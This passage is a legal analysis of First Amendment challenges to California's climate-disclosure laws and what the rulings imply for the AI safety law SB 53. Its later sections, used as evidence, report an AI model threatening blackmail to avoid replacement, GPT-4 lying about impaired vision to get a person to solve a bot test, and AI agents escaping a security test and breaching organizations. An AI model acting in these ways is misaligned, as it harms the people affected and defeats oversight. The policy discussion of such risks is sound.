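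Morrison Foerster pointed out that the judges did not explain their order, which left unclear whether they expected the Chamber to win or simply thought a temporary pause was fairer to both sides. At the oral argument on January 9, 2026, the judges spent much of their time on the difference between standardized data and narrative that depends on judgment, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument*. Their opinion relied heavily on that difference.

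### Why reports on a company's own emissions probably survive

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote the majority opinion. Judge Kiyo Matsumoto, a visiting trial judge from Brooklyn, joined her, and Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part. The judges were reviewing only the denial of a preliminary injunction, so each conclusion is about what is likely.

| Required report | Kind of speech | Test | Likely outcome | Vote on outcome |
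|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 and 2 emissions (SB 253) | Commercial | Intermediate scrutiny | Constitutional | 2–1 |
| Scope 3 emissions (SB 253) | Noncommercial | Strict scrutiny | Unconstitutional | 3–0 |
| Climate-related financial risk (SB 261) | Noncommercial | Strict scrutiny | Unconstitutional | 3–0 |

The majority classified Scope 1 and 2 reports as commercial speech because they contain factual information about a company's own operations and relate to "capital transactions," meaning decisions to invest in or lend to the company. Nguyen wrote that emissions figures "function like product warnings in capital markets," since high emissions may indicate a greater risk of poor returns. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes this part of the opinion at length.

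The comparison with product warnings helps the state by broadening the idea of commercial speech. In *Stolfi*, the Oregon drug-price case, the required information concerned a drug that people could buy. A manufacturer's total emissions are of little use to someone choosing a frozen lasagna, but under *Sanchez* the relevant transaction can be an investment in the company itself.

Nguyen also explained why these reports differed from those that had recently drawn strict scrutiny, as in *X Corp.* and *NetChoice*. A company reporting its emissions only has to give the numbers. It does not have to blame anyone, pass moral judgment on what it emits or "endorse the State's climate-policy positions." Disagreement over climate policy did not make the emissions figures a political statement.

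The court then applied intermediate scrutiny. It accepted two of California's three interests as substantial: giving investors accurate emissions data that only companies would otherwise have, and reducing emissions. It also found that the reports directly advanced both. For emissions reduction, it credited studies showing that emissions fell by roughly 7% to 8% under mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting. Nobody had yet filed a report under SB 253 when the case was argued, so California could not have measured the effect of its own law, and the court accepted evidence about comparable mandates as sufficient.

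According to Morrison Foerster, California's third interest, preventing misleading speech, failed for lack of evidence. The state pointed to companies that it said had deceived customers by promoting a green image or announcing climate targets. The court found no evidence in the record that companies that talk about climate change routinely mislead anyone. It also rejected one of the state's main examples, companies that use green branding while lobbying against climate legislation, because doing both is not inherently misleading. This part of the ruling did not change the outcome for Scope 1 and 2 because the other two interests were sufficient.

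The Chamber argued that California could have passed a narrower law by limiting the duty to publicly traded companies or by estimating companies' emissions itself. The court rejected both alternatives, according to WilmerHale. Under intermediate scrutiny, the existence of a less restrictive alternative does not by itself defeat a law. Because the court upheld the requirement under that test, it did not need to decide whether the more lenient Zauderer test applied, a question Judge Wright had answered in the state's favor.

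### Why reports on other companies' emissions probably fail

The Scope 3 requirement failed because the reports describe what other people do, even though they are also numbers and involve no apology or endorsement. According to the majority, quoted by WilmerHale, they concern "diffuse third-party conduct in the value chain" and are too loosely tied to the company's own operations and capital transactions to count as commercial speech. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny.

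The court was willing to assume that California's interests were compelling but found problems with tailoring, largely because of the quality of the data. A company does not hold its suppliers' and customers' emissions records, so the frozen-meal company would have to ask every farm and hauler for figures or multiply the tons of peas it bought by an industry average. The court concluded that neither method was accurate enough to justify forcing companies to report when the state had less burdensome options, such as voluntary reporting or producing estimates itself.

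The court also did not believe that investors needed the Scope 3 figures enough to justify requiring them, because it considered the effect of those emissions on a company's own risks and profits too remote. Morrison Foerster notes that California had studies on Scope 1 and 2 but offered no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

The court's distinction between a company's own emissions and other people's is not clear-cut, because Scope 2 emissions also come from someone else's facilities. Companies often estimate them from the average emissions of the local power grid. The difference from Scope 3 seems to be that a company knows how much electricity it bought and used, so its Scope 2 figure at least measures its own activity. A Scope 3 estimate may have to start from data about someone else's activity.

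The claim that Scope 3 emissions hardly matter to investors is also stronger for some businesses than for others. It is plausible for a maker of frozen meals but much less so for an oil company, most of whose Scope 3 emissions come from customers burning the fuel it sells. A tax on those emissions would fall on its main product. But the court treated Scope 3 as one category and did not uphold the requirement even for industries where those emissions are closely linked to profits.

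The Chamber proposed that the state estimate emissions itself instead of requiring either kind of emissions report. This proposal failed under intermediate scrutiny, but under strict scrutiny it helped defeat the Scope 3 requirement. The results differed partly because a company can measure its own fuel use better than a state agency can, while neither has good data on the fuel used by a supplier's tractors. The choice of test also mattered, because the state had far more to prove once the court had classified the speech as noncommercial.

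### Why climate-risk reports probably fail

All three judges agreed that California should be barred from enforcing SB 261 for now. The majority held that the law compelled noncommercial speech because companies had to disclose, "among other information, subjective ideological assessments." The majority said that, in practice, SB 261 made companies answer "a speculative and contested policy question" about climate change.

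According to Morrison Foerster, two kinds of judgment troubled the court. Companies had to predict uncertain matters, including future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations. They also had to judge how climate change should influence their business models and strategic planning. The court contrasted both with reports of past emissions from a company's operations. It concluded that the risk reports went beyond economic information connected to a transaction, and that companies had to express value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject within a framework set by the state.

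The result is a little surprising, since the same court had treated Scope 1 and 2 reports as commercial speech partly because investors could use them to judge financial risk. SB 261 required companies to report on financial risk directly, and an investor would probably learn more from a frank report of that risk than from an emissions figure. Relevance to investors therefore cannot be enough to make a required statement commercial. The statement also has to be sufficiently factual, and the court thought that SB 261's reports were not.

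The ruling leaves unclear how far the court's objection to predictions reaches. Nearly any account of business risk is partly a forecast. If the frozen-meal company says it expects the price of peas to rise, that is a prediction, but hardly an ideological one. The predictions before the court were mixed with questions about what a company ought to do, on a subject the court considered politically fraught. Because the court found SB 261 likely unconstitutional in its entirety, the ruling doesn't establish whether a law requiring only forecasts would have fared better. Some of what SB 261 requires may be plainly factual, such as whether a warehouse stands on a flood plain, but that did not save any part of the law at this stage.

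Once strict scrutiny applied, California had to show that it could not reach its goals in ways that burdened speech less. The court suggested that the state could inform investors by giving companies incentives to disclose information voluntarily. The state could also spread information that companies had already disclosed, according to the Reuters report *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026). California had not shown that SB 261 would reduce emissions. If the goal was to reduce them, the court reasoned, the state could encourage companies to cut emissions or regulate the emissions directly.

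Strict scrutiny compares burdens on speech, so a binding emissions limit, which compels none, can be the less restrictive option even though it could cost businesses far more than a report every two years. A better objection than cost is that direct regulation may not serve the same purpose. California's power to limit pollution is mostly confined to pollution inside the state, while a report can cover a company's exposure to climate change anywhere. Investors also wouldn't learn from even a very strict emissions limit whether a company's suppliers are running out of water.

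Nguyen acknowledged the problem the legislature was trying to address, warning in a passage Stempel quotes that climate change will increasingly force "social, economic, and political systems" to adapt. But she added that the First Amendment "limits the government's ability to compel speech," so even reports about a serious danger were subject to the usual rules.

### Judge Bennett's partial dissent

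Judge Bennett dissented and would have blocked both laws, including the Scope 1 and 2 requirements that the majority upheld. Those requirements, which cover the most basic emissions reports, survived by a single vote. No judge on the panel would have let California enforce more than the majority did.

WilmerHale describes Bennett as concurring in the judgment on the other parts of the case, which normally means that a judge agrees with the result without adopting all of the majority's reasons. Nguyen's analysis is still the opinion of the court because Matsumoto joined it, but Bennett may not have endorsed every step.

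Judges appointed by presidents of both parties were unwilling to let California demand the risk reports, though the panel disagreed about whether a state can demand emissions figures. Stempel points out that President Obama appointed Nguyen, President George W. Bush appointed Matsumoto and President Trump appointed Bennett.

### Reactions and the questions still open

Daryl Joseffer, who leads the Chamber's litigation arm, called the ruling an "important victory" that had stopped the "most onerous" requirements. He told Stempel that the Chamber would now seek permanent injunctions. The state attorney general and the California Air Resources Board, which runs the reporting programs, had no immediate comment. The Dispute Index reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta's office later defended the laws, as did the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group that had filed a brief supporting California.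 Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors and companies on sustainability, had also filed a brief for the state and reaffirmed its support for both laws.

The ruling left the November 10 deadline for Scope 1 and 2 reports in place. WilmerHale advises companies that accurate and well-documented figures are now more important, because the court upheld the reporting duty on the understanding that the reports are factual.

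The Scope 1 and 2 reporting requirement could still be blocked. The appeals court sent the case back to Judge Wright to decide whether the Scope 3 requirement is severable from the rest of SB 253. If it isn't, he would probably have to block the whole law, including the part that the majority found likely constitutional. California courts generally ask whether the remaining provisions make sense and work on their own, and whether the legislature would have passed them without the invalid part. SB 253's timetable helps the state on the first question, because companies were to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions for a year before Scope 3 reports began. On the second, the Chamber could argue that legislators wanted a full account of each company's emissions and would not have settled for a partial one.

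Both sides will also have another chance to prove their case before Wright. California could try to fill the gaps the appeals court identified, for instance with studies of whether Scope 3 reporting changes what companies and their suppliers do. Better evidence would help SB 261 less, because its main defect was the kind of statement it required. The legislature could instead write a new law, and Morrison Foerster mentions a possible bill in 2027.

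Either side could ask a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal. WilmerHale put the normal deadline at around November 23 and thought further review likely, given the split decision. News searches up to early December found no report of a petition. Rehearing would be risky for both sides. California could lose the Scope 1 and 2 reports while trying to revive SB 261, and the Chamber could lose its victory on SB 261 while trying to stop the emissions reports. The parties can also ask the Supreme Court to take the case, normally within 90 days. That deadline would fall in early February 2027, or later if someone has filed a timely petition for rehearing.

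## Deciding whether the lenient test for factual disclosures applies

In the climate case, California defended its rule on Scope 1 and 2 emissions without the lenient Zauderer test, because it had studies showing that emissions fall when companies have to report them. It will struggle to find equally good evidence for AI safety reports, since the first law requiring them took effect only in January 2026. The lenient test would therefore help the state a lot in a lawsuit over SB 53. Whether a judge would apply it depends on how broadly the judge reads Zauderer, a 1985 decision about a lawyer's newspaper advertisement, and on what "factual" and "uncontroversial" mean.

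### A lawyer's advertisement about fees

In the spring of 1982 Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Columbus, Ohio, advertised in 36 newspapers for clients injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. The advertisement included a drawing of the device and the promise "If there is no recovery, no legal fees are owed by our clients." Zauderer got more than 200 inquiries and filed lawsuits for 106 women. The state office that disciplines lawyers then filed a complaint against him. It objected, among other things, that the advertisement didn't mention that clients who lost might still have to pay the costs of the lawsuit, which lawyers distinguish from their fees. Ohio's supreme court publicly reprimanded him.

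In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the parts of the reprimand that punished Zauderer for the drawing and for giving legal advice, but upheld the part about costs. Each element of the modern test comes from the Court's reasons for upholding that part.

The Court reasoned that the First Amendment protects commercial speech mainly because consumers benefit from the information, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in withholding a fact. This is why the disclosure has to be factual. The Court then contrasted Ohio's rule, which required only "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of Zauderer's services, with laws that had forced people to profess beliefs, such as the license-plate motto requirement in *Wooley*. The Court was describing Ohio's rule and never defined "uncontroversial," but later courts turned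 the description into a condition for applying the lenient test.

Zauderer argued that Ohio should have to use the least restrictive means. The Court disagreed because a disclosure, unlike a ban, adds to what the public hears. The rule only had to be "reasonably related" to preventing deception. Ohio didn't need a survey to prove that people confuse "fees" with "costs," since the risk was obvious. But the Court warned that an unjustified or unduly burdensome requirement might still violate the First Amendment by discouraging people from advertising.

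Justice William Brennan, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, thought this was too lenient on the state. He agreed that states could require disclosures in advertisements but wanted them to show that a requirement directly advanced a substantial interest and went no further than reasonably necessary. That standard is close to intermediate scrutiny, and the Ninth Circuit required roughly the same showing from Oregon and California in its two most recent reporting cases.

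### Whether the test covers more than deception

The sentence in *Zauderer* that states the rule mentions only the state's interest in preventing deception. The reasoning is broader, because an advertiser's interest in withholding a fact is just as small when the state wants the fact published for another purpose. Judges have disagreed for decades about whether to follow the rule as stated or the broader reasoning.

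The leading decision for the wide reading of *Zauderer* is *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014), from the full D.C. Circuit. A federal rule required labels on cuts of meat to name the countries where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. The court upheld the rule under *Zauderer* without relying on a need to prevent deception. It cited the long history of country-of-origin labels, shoppers' interest in the information and the labels' usefulness during an outbreak of food poisoning. It also required little proof that the rule would work, since shoppers can plainly learn the country from a label that names it.

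The Second Circuit, which would hear an appeal over New York's RAISE Act, had gone at least as far in *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001). Vermont required labels telling buyers that some light bulbs contained mercury and explaining how to dispose of them. The labels were meant mainly to keep mercury out of the environment, which would protect people who might never have bought a bulb. The case is therefore a useful precedent for AI safety laws, which also aim mostly to protect people other than the customer.

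A year after the meat case, a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit read *Zauderer* more narrowly in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015). To cut off money to armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Congress had told companies to investigate whether certain minerals in their products, including tin and gold, came from the region. Some then had to state in a report and on their websites that the products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free.'" The panel held 2–1 that *Zauderer* covered advertising and labels at the point of sale, not reports like these. It added that the government had only speculated that the statement would reduce the fighting, and that the wording implied moral responsibility for a war. Judge Sri Srinivasan dissented, partly because the law defined the phrase and companies could explain it to readers.

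A safety report on a developer's website looks more like a conflict-minerals report than a meat label. If courts in California followed the D.C. Circuit panel, which they don't have to do, SB 53's public reports would probably not qualify for the Zauderer test, however factual they were. The panel also left most of the conflict-minerals rule in place, so companies still had to trace their minerals and file reports, but without the phrase the panel rejected.

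Some judges and litigants want to limit the test to its original purpose of correcting deceptive advertising. Judge Janice Rogers Brown dissented in the meat case on that ground. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a free-enterprise group that often files briefs in these cases, cites her dissent and a 1994 Supreme Court decision that described required disclaimers as a "check against deception or confusion." It argues that *Zauderer* relaxed the usual rules because governments have always had the power to fight fraud, and that the relaxed rules make no sense where there is no fraud. The group concedes that many appeals courts disagree. Supreme Court Justice Clarence Thomas said in 2010 that he was willing to reexamine *Zauderer* altogether.

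xAI is making a similar argument against California's training-data law. As Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains, the company wants the test limited to disclosures that prevent deception in advertising or, failing that, to speech that proposes a transaction. He warns that this would also threaten ordinary disclosure rules in finance, health and the environment. The trial judge did decline to apply Zauderer, noting how rarely the Supreme Court had used it outside misleading advertising.

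The Ninth Circuit has blocked two well-known cancer warnings that California defended as factual, so Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology overstate the record when they say that courts have "consistently upheld" disclosure requirements under Zauderer.

The narrow reading fits the exact words of the 1985 holding better, and the Supreme Court has upheld disclosures under the test only where advertising might mislead. But the wide reading fits the Court's reasoning better and is the law in the Ninth Circuit, which accepted it in a case about cell phones. Under the narrow reading, a state could still defend an ingredient-list requirement under intermediate scrutiny, but it would have to produce evidence that such rules are not now thought to need.

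Under the narrow reading, California could try to show that developers' marketing misleads customers unless a safety report goes with it. The climate ruling suggests that judges would want solid evidence. If green branding isn't inherently misleading when a company also lobbies against climate bills, a developer that calls its model safe while opposing AI regulation hasn't necessarily deceived anyone either. California would need examples of safety claims that were misleading given the developer's own test results.

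### What counts as factual

A required statement can be accurate and still not be "purely factual." In the conflict-minerals case, companies did not have to misstate where their tin came from. The objection was to the moral judgment in the wording, because the D.C. Circuit thought the government was making companies confess to having blood on their hands. The meat packers made a milder version of this complaint about the word "slaughtered." It failed, in part because the rule let them write "harvested" instead.

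Pictures are harder to classify. In *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. FDA* (2024), tobacco companies challenged 11 new cigarette warnings that had to cover the top half of the front and back of every pack. Each included a realistic color image, such as a foot with amputated toes. The companies said the images were meant to frighten rather than inform. The Fifth Circuit upheld the warnings, reasoning that a frightening image can still be factual. The D.C. Circuit had struck down an earlier set of images in 2012, in an opinion by Judge Brown, but it later rejected her view that *Zauderer* applied only to disclosures that prevent deception, in *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014).

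The Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal in November 2024. That refusal set no precedent, but it left the Fifth Circuit's reasoning in place. In January 2025, a Texas trial judge postponed the warnings on a separate ground, that the agency had probably exceeded its authority under the statute.

As in *Stolfi*, reasons can count as facts. In *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023), the Fifth Circuit considered a federal rule that made companies explain why they were buying back their own shares. It held that the explanations were factual and uncontroversial under *Zauderer*, although it found the rule unlawful because the agency had handled the rulemaking badly. The case is one of the best precedents for SB 53's requirement that a developer justify material changes to its safety framework, because a company knows its own reasons and the Fifth Circuit is not known for favoring regulators.

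Forecasts and evaluations are less likely to qualify for the lenient test. In its brief in the climate case, the Washington Legal Foundation listed the disclosures that SB 261 required by incorporating an outside reporting standard. Companies had to say whether executives' pay depended on climate targets, a fact anyone with the contracts could check. They also had to say how resilient their strategies would be under different climate scenarios, which required a forecast. If they left anything out, they had to explain the gap and how they would fill it. The foundation said companies had to "parrot" the state's views or explain why they didn't share them. That criticism is a bit overstated for the pay question, but a company that doesn't believe climate change should guide its planning would find it hard to answer the resilience question without saying so.

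SB 53 also mixes checkable facts, such as the extent to which outside evaluators took part in an assessment, with judgments, such as whether a mitigation is adequate.

### How an abortion case gave force to "uncontroversial"

Courts paid little attention to the word "uncontroversial" until the Supreme Court decided *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*) in 2018.

California required licensed pregnancy centers to post a notice saying that the state offered free or low-cost family planning, prenatal care and abortion, with a phone number to call. The notice was true, but many pregnancy centers oppose abortion and try to persuade women not to have one. The Court held 5–4 that the Zauderer test didn't apply, because the notice described the state's services rather than the centers' own and mentioned abortion, which the Court called "anything but an 'uncontroversial'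 topic" (quoted in Sokhansanj and Arnold).

A state can lose even under the lenient Zauderer test. In NIFLA v. Becerra, California required unlicensed pregnancy centers to disclose that they weren't licensed medical facilities. That disclosure seems uncontroversial, but the Supreme Court didn't decide whether Zauderer applied, because the requirement failed either way. California had shown only a hypothetical risk that women were confused, and the notice had to appear in advertisements in as many as 13 languages. A billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to carry a 29-word government statement.

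The majority added that it did not question health and safety warnings "long considered permissible," or purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. In a case about AI, a developer will say that risk reports are too new to have been "long considered permissible." California will point to the second half of the sentence, which doesn't require product disclosures to be long established.

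SB 53 also avoids the first problem in *NIFLA* because it requires developers to describe their own models and practices, rather than a service the state would prefer people to use.

### Political disputes and scientific disputes

*NIFLA* involved a political and moral dispute, and the Court didn't decide whether a disagreement among scientists also makes a statement controversial. Appeals courts have since ruled on several health and safety messages, and their decisions are hard to reconcile.

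| Case | Required message | What people disputed | First Amendment result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CTIA v. Berkeley* (Ninth Circuit, 2019) | Carrying a phone in a pocket may exceed federal radiation guidelines | Whether that much radiation does any harm | Allowed |
| *California Chamber of Commerce v. CERT* (Ninth Circuit, 2022) | Acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, is known to cause cancer | Whether eating it causes cancer in people | Blocked |
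| *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (Ninth Circuit, 2023) | The weedkiller glyphosate may cause cancer | Whether it does | Blocked |
| *Maryland Shall Issue v. Anne Arundel County* (Fourth Circuit, 2024) | Gun shops must hand out leaflets on preventing suicide | Gun policy, more than the facts about suicide | Allowed |
| *R.J. Reynolds v. FDA* (Fifth Circuit, 2024) | Smoking causes specific diseases, with pictures | Mostly the pictures, not the diseases | Allowed |

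After the Supreme Court sent the phone case back for reconsideration in light of *NIFLA*, the Ninth Circuit read that ruling fairly narrowly and reached the same result as before. It reasoned that Berkeley's notice described existing federal guidelines and didn't make retailers take sides in "a heated political controversy," even if they thought the guidelines were far too cautious. Judge Michelle Friedland dissented because she thought the notice would lead an ordinary customer to believe that carrying a phone in a pocket was dangerous, which Berkeley hadn't tried to prove.

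Four years later the glyphosate majority reasoned more like Friedland. The World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. The US Environmental Protection Agency and several other regulators had concluded that it was not likely to be. California offered a softer warning that reported both positions, and each sentence in it was accurate. The court still refused to apply Zauderer, because the warning as a whole conveyed to shoppers that the product was dangerous when most of the authorities thought otherwise. The warning then failed intermediate scrutiny, partly because California could publicize its own opinion of glyphosate.

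Acrylamide forms when people fry potatoes, bake bread or roast coffee beans. The standard warning said that acrylamide was "known" to California to cause cancer. The evidence came largely from experiments on laboratory animals, and studies of people who ate it in food hadn't shown the same effect. The Ninth Circuit thought the word "known" would mislead consumers into believing that the danger to them was established. In May 2025 a trial judge permanently barred the state from requiring the warning on food.

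The text of Berkeley's notice relied on a federal guideline, while the cancer warnings relied on a contested judgment about harm. Both still leave an impression of danger, and Friedland had a point about how customers read warnings. A court that gives more weight to that impression than to the words can block either one.

The Fifth Circuit has given the clearest definition of "controversial." In the cigarette case, it said that a statement can be controversial because its truth isn't settled or because its subject raises "a live, contentious political dispute." The Ninth Circuit has taken much the same position, though less clearly. Either kind of dispute can take a statement outside Zauderer, but a dispute about a related subject isn't enough. The Fourth Circuit allowed the suicide leaflets, despite the heated political dispute over guns, because the facts in them were not seriously in doubt.

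The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) proposed a much wider definition of "controversial" in an August brief in *ABA v. Paxton*, a case against Texas. It argued that a required message is controversial whenever it works against the company's proposed sale. On that view, a cigarette warning would be controversial because it discourages people from buying cigarettes, as it is meant to. This definition would be hard to reconcile with what the Supreme Court said about health warnings in *NIFLA*. If courts adopted it, the most useful parts of an AI safety report would not qualify for the lenient test because they might put customers off.

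### Why courts often skip the question

A court can assume that Zauderer doesn't apply and test the law under intermediate scrutiny. If the law passes, it would also have passed Zauderer's more lenient test, so the court doesn't have to decide what "uncontroversial" means or whether Zauderer covers only disclosures meant to prevent deception.

The Ninth Circuit did this with Oregon's drug-price reports in 2025 and, according to WilmerHale, again with Scope 1 and 2 emissions in November 2026. These are the most important recent appellate rulings on the subject. The wide reading from the phone case is still binding in the Ninth Circuit, but a state can no longer count on benefiting from it.

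A court can skip deciding whether Zauderer applies only if the law survives intermediate scrutiny. Zauderer's scope therefore matters more when the evidentiary record is weak, because the law is then more likely to fail intermediate scrutiny and need the more lenient test to survive. The Supreme Court could hear the Oregon case without settling that scope.

### What could be uncontroversial about catastrophic AI risk

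Some experts consider the risk of an AI catastrophe one of the most urgent problems in the world, while others think the fear is mostly speculation. Governments disagree as well, and AI regulation has become a political issue. If a dispute about the general subject were enough to make a disclosure controversial, no AI safety disclosure could qualify as uncontroversial.

The cases don't go that far, and the outcome should depend on what the company has to assert. Consider three invented statements that a law might require about a new model:

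- "Advanced AI models pose a risk of catastrophe to the public."
- "This model could help someone build a biological weapon."
- "We asked 40 people without training in biology to plan the steps of a dangerous experiment. Those who used the model completed 12 of 20 steps on average, and those who used only a search engine completed 7."

The first has the same defect as the glyphosate warning, perhaps to a greater degree, because the state would make every developer endorse one side of a debate about the whole technology. A developer that thinks the risk is imaginary would have to tell its customers that it is real.

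The second is about a particular product, which helps, but "could" is ambiguous. It might mean that the model gave useful answers in a laboratory test, or that a real attacker would succeed with its help. The acrylamide ruling shows the danger of inferring real-world harm from artificial tests. Such tests may be weak evidence of that harm, just as tumors in rats may be weak evidence that toast causes cancer in people.

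The third is the safest. People who dismiss AI risk and people who worry about it can agree that the company ran the test and got those numbers. They may disagree about whether 40 people were enough, whether the test covered the hard steps or whether a search engine was the right comparison, but those questions concern what the result means, and the company can add its own view on all of them. Berkeley's phone notice was acceptable for much the same reason, because people could dispute the danger without disputing what the guideline said.

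A statement that no test took place is also factual. Disclosing that "we did not test whether the model could evade our monitoring" may be more embarrassing than disclosing any result, but that doesn't make the statement controversial in the sense the Fifth Circuit described.

SB 53 is closer to the third statement than to the first. It doesn't give developers a warning to recite, and a company that found no meaningful risk in its assessment can say so. This makes SB 53 easier to defend than the glyphosate law, but it doesn't settle the question, because the Ninth Circuit objected in *X Corp.* to the categories the state had chosen.

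A developer could make the same objection to the term "catastrophic risk," arguing that when California asks how it assesses such a risk, the state makes it accept that the risk is real enough to assess. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators not to make businesses adopt the government's framing of contested issues, and they seem to have this kind of framing in mind. But the statute defines the term by deaths, injuries and property damage, and a company can test for something it doesn't expect to find. The objection becomes more serious if the company has to go beyond what it tested and say how much danger remains, because experts disagree about how much there is.

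## Weighing the state's reasons against the burden on the company

Once a judge chooses a test for one of SB 53's duties, California has to say why it imposed the duty and support that reason with evidence. The judge then weighs the reason against the burden on the developer. The same reason can satisfy one test and fail another, mostly because courts demand more proof under stricter tests.

### How much proof each test demands

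Under the Zauderer test, a state can rely largely on common sense, as Ohio did when it argued that people confuse legal fees with costs. But the problem still has to be real, and California lost over its notice for unlicensed pregnancy centers because it had shown only a hypothetical one.

Intermediate scrutiny requires more of the state, which must prove that the harm is real and that its rule will materially reduce it. In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), the Supreme Court applied that standard and struck down a Florida ban on accountants approaching potential business clients in person. Florida said the ban prevented fraud, but it offered no studies or anecdotes about accountants defrauding people this way. Two years later, in *Florida Bar v. Went For It*, the Court said the proof can include studies and anecdotes from other places, and sometimes history, consensus and common sense. In the climate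 case, the Ninth Circuit likewise credited studies of other emissions-reporting mandates.

*Edenfield* also bars judges from replacing the state's stated interests with better ones of their own, so California's lawyers have to choose their reasons carefully.

Strict scrutiny gives the state much less room for uncertainty about the harm it wants to prevent. California restricted the sale of violent video games to minors, relying on psychological research that showed at most a correlation between the games and aggression. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court held that this evidence was not enough because the state bears the risk of uncertainty. That rule is a poor fit for AI safety laws, since uncertainty about the danger is a large part of the reason for passing them.

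The state's interest can itself fail under strict scrutiny. On October 29, 2026, in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (Tallman, 2026), the Ninth Circuit kept in place an injunction against a California law that barred employers from punishing workers who skipped meetings about the employer's religious or political opinions. California said the law protected a captive audience, but the court said that neither it nor the Supreme Court had ever accepted that interest as a reason for this kind of speech restriction. That objection does not apply to preventing mass deaths, but it might apply to a newer interest, such as making AI developers easier to check.

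### Evidence that the danger is real

Everyone will accept that California has an interest in preventing catastrophes, so the dispute will be about whether AI models pose a risk of one and whether the required reports reduce that risk.

The legislature worded its findings cautiously. According to the text in AGORA, it found "concern" that advanced systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks," including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Most of the supporting evidence appears in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour and obtained detailed instructions for making them. In 2022, researchers altered a drug-design system to favor toxic molecules, and it generated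 40,000 potential chemical weapons within six hours. In an experiment, Anthropic's researchers told a Claude model that a newer version would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The model indicated that it would blackmail the engineer.

A challenger could attack each of these examples. The students' instructions don't prove that an amateur could carry them out. A search engine might also have provided some of the same information, and SB 53 excludes such information from its definition of catastrophic risk. The drug-design system was a specialized tool, while the law covers general-purpose models. The blackmail happened in a scenario researchers invented, so a judge would have to infer a real-world danger from an artificial setting, as with the animal tests in the acrylamide case.

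The committee acknowledged that experts disagree considerably about rogue AI. It also quoted the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the research by nearly 100 experts, on the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for proof, it may be too late. After *Brown*, a judge applying strict scrutiny would probably hold the lack of proof against the state. Intermediate scrutiny gives the state more room to act as a precaution, provided it can point to more than a theory.

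California gained better evidence in July 2026. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that an autonomous agent running on some of its most advanced models had broken out of a security test and reached the internet. The agent then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and datasets, and compromised its systems while pursuing the objective OpenAI had given it, according to *OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). By July 31, Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had breached three organizations, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026).

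These incidents make it very hard to describe cyberattacks carried out by AI without human direction as hypothetical. The legislature had already named AI hacking and loss of control as its concerns in 2025, so the incidents support a reason it gave before they happened. California can point to this record if a challenger objects that it is justifying the law in hindsight.

The incidents fit the law's purpose better than they fit its incident-reporting duty. Most reporting categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, which these breaches apparently didn't cause, so the developers may not have had to report them. According to the committee analysis, legislators narrowed several categories to incidents that actually cause harm, partly to satisfy the bill's opponents. The change reduced the burden on developers but weakened the duty's connection to the best evidence for the law.

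The incidents more strongly support the duty to send the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use, because OpenAI's agent escaped during an internal test. They also support the requirement that the public framework cover models that get around the developer's oversight. They provide little evidence about biological weapons, where California would still have to rely on experiments.

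### The objection that a report cannot stop a catastrophe

A challenger will point out that publishing a document on a website doesn't stop a rogue agent. The Hugging Face breach seems to have happened while SB 53 was in force. The legislature found that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care," which is a matter of conduct rather than speech. In the climate case, the Ninth Circuit counted direct regulation of emissions as an alternative that burdened speech less.

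California can first argue that SB 53 makes developers follow the frameworks they publish. If a company promises to have outsiders test every new model and then skips the tests, an employee or a researcher can compare the promise with what happened, and the attorney general can seek a penalty. This is a good reason to require written frameworks but a weaker reason to require their publication, because the state could enforce a framework filed in confidence. California would have to show that outside readers notice violations or weak promises that a small state office would miss.

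A second answer is that disclosure helps the state learn what to regulate. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future rules without freezing the technology. The committee's own analysis, for example, took the blackmail experiment from a system card that Anthropic had published. It took another example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, in which the model tried to hire a person to solve a test meant to block bots and claimed to have impaired vision. At least some people in government evidently read these documents and use them in writing laws. A challenger would add that both companies published them before SB 53 required anything.

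The expert support for this approach came from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Governor Newsom convened after vetoing a stricter safety bill in 2024. Its June 2025 final report strongly emphasized transparency and reporting, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, and Senator Wiener rewrote SB 53 the following month to reflect it. The group drew partly on the history of the tobacco and oil industries, whose companies knew more about the harm from their products than they told the public. Under *Florida Bar*, a state can rely on history and expert agreement of this kind, though a recommendation to require disclosure doesn't measure its effects.

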